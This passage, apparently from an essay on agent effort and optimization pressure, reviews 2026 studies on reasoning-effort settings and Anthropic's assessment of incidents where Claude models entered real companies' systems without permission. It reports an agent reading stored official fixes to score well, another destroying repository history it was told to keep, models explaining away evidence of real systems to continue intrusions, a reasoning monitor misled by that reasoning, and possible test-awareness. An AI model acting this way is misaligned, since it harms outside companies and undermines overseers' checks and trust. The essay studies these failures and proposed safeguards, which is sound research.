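Their remedy is a procedure called E3, short for "estimate, execute, expand." The agent first estimates how many files the task involves, from the wording of the request and at most one quick search. It then makes the smallest change that might work and checks the result. If the check fails, it widens its search by one level, keeping what it has already learned, and tries again.

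Yin and Feng tested E3 on 121 simulated editing tasks. Their measure of resource use adds up time, tokens, tool calls and files read in full.

| Method | Tasks solved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read every file first | 100% | 122.9 |
| Search, then read the relevant files | 100% | 22.1 |
| E3 | 100% | 18.6 |
| Cheapest possible solution | 100% | 11.7 |

E3 cost 85% less than reading everything, but only 16% less than the more sensible alternative. On the hardest tasks, the alternative cost less because E3 sometimes started too small and had to try again.

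The agent solved only 85% of tasks without the option to expand, and removing the estimate instead left it solving every task but at 20% higher cost. When Yin and Feng reworded the requests to defeat the estimator, its accuracy fell from 85% to 67%, yet E3 still solved every task at only 9% higher cost. An agent can therefore judge difficulty poorly in advance and still do well if it can reliably detect its mistakes afterwards.

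Savings were much smaller in a test with a real model. GPT-4o, an older model, made five edits to a real software library, three times under each of three sets of instructions. With E3 it used 18% fewer tokens than when told to read everything first, and 4% fewer than with a standard approach. One reason is that GPT-4o opened only one to four files even when told to read everything, whereas the simulated agent averaged more than eight.

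The simulation also assumes that an agent can make any edit correctly once it has seen the right text. A real model might make mistakes that wider reading would have prevented. The procedure depends on a check that catches errors before they do harm. Software tests often provide one, but an invoice agent that pays first and widens its search only after a complaint may already have lost the money. Starting small is safest where feedback is prompt and mistakes are reversible, as in a controlled environment.

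### Choosing how hard to think

Many language models now have a setting for reasoning effort, which the user usually chooses before knowing how hard the task is. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared these settings in eight recent models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 5. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Switching reasoning off didn't always save money. On such tasks, GPT-5.6-luna made four times as many calls with reasoning off as at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

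Models usually solved more tasks overall at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to extra-high effort on 89 terminal tasks, it solved five that it had failed before and failed eight that it had solved. Sun and colleagues ran each of these tasks only once per level, and in a repeated test on other tasks, reversals occurred about as often as chance would produce them, so the extra thinking may not have caused the losses.

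The models couldn't reliably choose the right level from a description of the task. Starting at the lowest level and moving up only after an answer failed a check worked better, and solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest level. That is almost bound to happen when the check is reliable, because the agent succeeds if its answer at any level is right. The more useful finding is that this method also cost less for most of the proprietary models. Like E3, it tests the result instead of predicting how hard the task will be.

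Too much reasoning can also make an answer worse. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured the accuracy of six models at various points in their reasoning. Much of the reasoning came after accuracy had peaked, and accuracy dropped from its peak by an average of 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Some of this drop may be due to the optimizer's curse, since the peak is the highest of several noisy measurements. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) found both too much and too little reasoning in an agent system tested on mathematics and general-assistant tasks.

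Other researchers are training agents to set their effort at each step. *Ares* (2026) predicts how much effort the next action needs, and Yin and Feng report that it cut reasoning tokens by up to 52.7% with a similar success rate. *PORA* (2026) estimates the value of computation by running a task twice from the same point, once with short reasoning and once with long, and comparing the final results and total computation. It also accounts for the budget that later steps will need, because long reasoning that is worthwhile when the budget is large may be a mistake when it is small.

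These studies measure whether agents spend the right amount of search effort, not whether they lower their optimization pressure on unfamiliar tasks. But Sun and colleagues found signs that search effort and optimization pressure can rise together. In one set of software repair tasks, the project's stored history sometimes contained the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at extra-high effort. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success at extra-high effort fell from 77% to 59%. The test score was a proxy for skill at repairing software, and at higher effort the agent more often found a way to score well without that skill.

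Another task was to clean up a code repository. GLM-5.2 passed in its lower-effort run, but at its highest effort level it rewrote the repository's history and removed a saved change it was supposed to preserve.

### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models entered real companies' systems without permission. The models were doing security exercises built by an outside partner. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. This false description of their environment implied a limit on the damage they could do, and that limit didn't exist.

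Anthropic analysed three of the cases in depth, and the models went wrong in different ways. Claude Mythos 5 kept describing real systems as part of a simulation. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that it was seeing real systems at only about 1% of its steps. It could recognize the evidence, but it explained it away when it was already pursuing a plan.

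Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part, and did not work out that it had no permission to act. In replays, further proof that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was forbidden reduced the share of replays in which the model kept interacting with the system from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

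In the third case, an unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly decided it was a replica. Much later, it recognized a real company's name and stopped. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time.

Replays of the Mythos 5 incident give the most direct evidence on lowering optimization pressure. At one decision point, the model said the systems might be real in about 11% of replays. Stronger signs that they were real raised that share to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time in both cases. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet made it abandon its original route every time, but it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of those replays.

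When asked for the chance that its target was real, Mythos 5 said 5%, then lowered the figure to 1% or 2% when the questioner asked why it was continuing. Even these low probabilities would justify restraint. Suppose ordinary behaviour does no hidden harm in a simulation but 5 units of harm per action on real systems, on a scale where the best possible score is 1. If search takes negligible effort, a 5% chance that the systems are real gives a k of 0.25 and a best accepted fraction of 71%. A 1% chance gives a best accepted fraction of 32%. An agent that is certain it is in a simulation would see no reason to limit its pressure.

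Two of Anthropic's experiments suggest ways to make agents stop. Reminding Mythos 5 which systems its task covered stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder came just before the model's next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. The research model abandoned its task every time when its original target had just become unavailable and Anthropic gave it a way to quit without penalty. Agents may therefore need reminders at the moment of decision and an acceptable way to give up, as well as good judgement.

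The incidents also support having a separate component judge the situation directly from the evidence. An Anthropic monitor that reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning didn't help with the research model, whose actions alone gave the monitor too little sign of harm.

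Anthropic found no single cause in training, but it suggests that its models may lean towards believing they are in a simulation because so many of their training tasks are simulations. If so, they learned a habit that was usually right in training but is dangerous outside it. Adding more training tasks that reward respecting limits, including impossible tasks in which the model should stop, lowered a score for biased reasoning from 4.1 to 2.8 on a 10-point scale. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it feared they would make the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake.

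Anthropic has since tested newer models in simulated versions of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly saying that the environment was simulated, so the results can't show how often the models would make the same mistake on real systems. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they can tell they are being tested.
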